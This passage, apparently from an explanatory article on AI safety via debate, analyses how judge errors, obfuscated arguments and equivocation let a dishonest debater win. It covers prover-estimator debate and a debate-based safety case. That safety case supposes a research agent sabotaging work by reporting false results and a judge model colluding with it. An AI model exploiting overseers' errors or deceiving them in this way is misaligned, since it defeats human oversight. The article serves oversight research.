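$$1 - (1-e)^m$$

With an error rate of 1% and 200 claims, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

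| Judge's error rate | 1 possible claim | 20 claims | 200 claims | 2,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

A judge that is 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims can be wrong in most debates if a debater has 200 claims to choose from. To keep the risk of a wrong decision below 5%, the judge's error rate would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

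The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If all 200 depended on the same piece of knowledge, the judge would probably get them all right or all wrong, and the risk would be close to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the debater can tell which claims the judge will get wrong. Rewarding debaters for winning can teach them this, as happened in the mathematics experiments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. People also make systematic errors that debaters could find, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause such errors.

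### Would a jury help?

One suggestion in the 2018 proposal was to replace the single judge with a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. If three judges each err on 1% of final claims and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of claims. A debater with 200 claims to choose from then has about a 6% chance of finding one that the majority misjudges, compared with 87% for a single judge.

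If the judges share half of their errors, the figure rises to about 64%. Adding more judges would barely reduce it, because a debater can aim for the 0.5% of claims that all of them get wrong. The tests of panels showed that juries of language models share many errors, so 64% is probably the better estimate for them.

Choosing the jury at random also helps if the debaters don't know who will serve, because they then have to rely on mistakes that many possible jurors would make rather than on the quirks of one judge.

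### A rule that allows for some mistakes

Another approach is to accept only arguments that would survive a few wrong rulings. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic may overrule the judge on any questions it chooses, up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that holds up even when the judge is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of questions.

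In the prime debate, the critic would use this power to correct the judge on 341. But it could also declare a real prime composite, which would defeat a proposer who gave the true total. A proposer therefore cannot defend an exact count under this rule. It could still defend a claim that there are at least 75,000 primes, because even if the critic overruled the judge on 1,000 of the million numbers, at least 77,498 primes would remain.

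A commenter on the post pointed out a more serious problem, which is that the claims that matter to any one question may be a tiny share of all questions. Whether our tenant can sublet depends on a few lines in her lease, and a critic could overrule the judge on all of them without coming near its limit. This objection applies if the critic sees the question before deciding which rulings to overrule, as it does in the post's more detailed version of the protocol.

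The judge's measured error rate also depends on which questions are used to measure it. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters keep bringing it strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. Researchers can see which questions the debaters bring, but they still need correct answers to measure the judge's errors on them. One reply in the discussion suggested estimating the error rate by giving teams of experts more time on some questions, but this would miss any mistake the experts share with the judge.

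### When truth wins before a judge with limited patience

A judge can also go wrong without misjudging any claim, if the debate ends too soon. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a simple model. The world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each, for $N$ rounds. They can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. The judge correctly updates its beliefs on the facts it has seen. Each debater tries to have the answer closer to the judge's final belief.

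If the answer depends on no more than $N$ facts, the truth wins, because either debater could reveal all of them on its own. With just one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- In an unfair question, one side has more to prove. If the tenant may sublet only when ten conditions hold, and all ten do, the honest debater has to show every one of them. The other side only has to avoid helping.
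- In an unstable debate, the last fact can overturn everything before it. An example is whether an odd or an even number of conditions hold.
- In a question with distracting evidence, the dishonest side can raise an alarming point that has a good answer, and the honest side has to use a turn to give it. Enough of these points can use up the debate.

Unfair questions seem to be a less serious problem if debaters can make broader claims. The honest debater could say that all ten conditions hold and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. A judge would learn a lot from the opponent's silence, but the judge in the model ignores it. Kovařík and Carey consider broader claims like this critical to the success of debate.

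The model works better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the honest side has ten facts that each double the odds in its favour, and the dishonest side has two that each multiply the odds against the honest side by eight. All the evidence together favours the truth by $2^{10}/8^2$, or 16 to 1. But after two rounds, the evidence the judge has seen gives odds of $2^2/8^2$, or 16 to 1 against the truth. The sides are level after six rounds, and the honest side leads from the seventh.

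Real evidence is often less independent than this. If the ten facts all came from one unreliable witness, the judge should not double the odds ten times. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may not work on fuzzy research questions, partly because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Kovařík and Carey also find that a debate is probably not leading to the truth if its result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the final beliefs that the two orders produce.

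They left biased judges to future work, but noted that with such a judge, failures that occur only in their model's worst cases might become normal. When the evidence is independent, a wrong starting belief does limited harm. A judge whose initial odds were 16 times too low would need four more of the honest side's facts to reach the same conclusion. A judge that misreads the facts is harder to correct, because each further fact of the same kind can move it the wrong way.

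### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 result assumes that the critic can find the false part of a false answer. The critic often can't, because the proposer may break an easy question into pieces that are too hard for either debater. This produces an obfuscated argument, which both debaters may know is flawed although neither can locate the flaw. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the judge makes no mistakes.

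*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the proposer claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The critic knows from a quick test that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. The proposer divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The critic can only guess which range to challenge. If this continues for six rounds, with the proposer splitting the chosen range into ten each time, the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular factor.

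Changing who wins when the critic finds no flaw doesn't solve the problem. If the proposer wins, it can win with false answers. If the critic wins, it can defeat every honest argument that is too long to check. Obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in debate experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020.

An earlier protocol avoided them by making the proposer write out a complete argument that a person could check in full. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to write out the whole argument.

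### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task. The first debater, now called the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

In each round, the prover first says whether the estimator's existing probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator then assigns probabilities to the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. The prover gains if the probability moves in the direction it predicted and loses if it moves the other way, in proportion to the size of the change. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim, and the estimator's probability is compared with that ruling.

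In the factoring example, suppose that only one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it and rates the overall claim as certainly false. The prover then has to find an error in these probabilities. It can't locate the factor either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of the same tactic, the estimator is off by at most one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

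Honest arguments pay a price for this, because an estimator can also express doubt about many true subclaims at once. A small doubt about each might add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. To rule this out, the protocol requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being changed from its true value,

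$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low $\rho$ means the argument can contain some errors without its conclusion changing. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

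A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho$ is 100. This is the maximum for an argument with 100 subclaims, because $\rho$ never exceeds the number of subclaims.

The theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument that it fully understands can secure a minimum reward against any estimator. It also guarantees that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing too much more computing power. This second guarantee holds even if the argument is unstable. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

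Stability also determines how quickly training could work. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a critic that guesses in ordinary recursive debate catches the flaw about once in a million debates. If $\rho$ is 4, the prover-estimator protocol should give a useful training signal after on the order of $4^6$ debates, or about 4,000.

These results come with major caveats. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it can't be run, because it needs the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is more than a billion when $q = 10$. The 2025 version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.

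The theorem also assumes the judge's rulings are correct. Rewards increase from round to round, so the last reward, which depends on the judge, can be the largest. If the judge errs in that round, the prover can earn far more than the reward guaranteed for arguing honestly. With $\rho$ at 4 and six levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward is 1/16,384 of the largest possible reward in the last round. An estimator can protect itself by learning to predict the judge's mistakes, but then the debate converges on what the judge believes, as it did in the prime example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

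### Judge error in a debate-based safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) considered what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

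The argument has four parts. Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. An agent that plays well rarely gives wrong answers. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks the judge about each one. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers are mostly true despite the judge's mistakes.

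One plan for training AI through debate uses a model in place of human judges. It focuses on systematic judge errors because random ones are expected to average out during training. People's judgements may be systematically wrong, and the model's rulings may differ systematically from those judgements. The developer has to put a limit on both kinds of error.

For the human part, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. On those questions, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be, because, as the steering calculation shows, an acceptable rate depends on how many final claims the debaters can choose from.

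The main worry about the model part is that the judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. The proposed evidence is a set of tests showing that the judge isn't capable of such deception, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether these tests would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

A judge that rules correctly on every final claim could still support a false conclusion if a debater uses one word in different senses in different branches of the argument. In the lease debate, "tenant" might mean the person who signed the lease in one branch and anyone living in the flat in another. Each branch could be sound, but the judge sees only one of them, so it wouldn't notice the change in meaning. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, although some other protocols penalise such inconsistencies.

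Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Their suggestions include giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

The fourth part of the safety case limits the damage from any remaining errors. The agent works in an offline data centre that the developer resets after each task, so a plan that needs many harmful actions should fail. The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, the developer has to show that about ten bad actions, with some margin for chance, are too few to sabotage the research.

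The company also holds several debates about each finished research paper and uses the paper only if it passes every time. This works well against random errors. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass all five of five debates once in 100,000 attempts. But if the paper depends on a claim that the judge always gets wrong, it can pass every debate.
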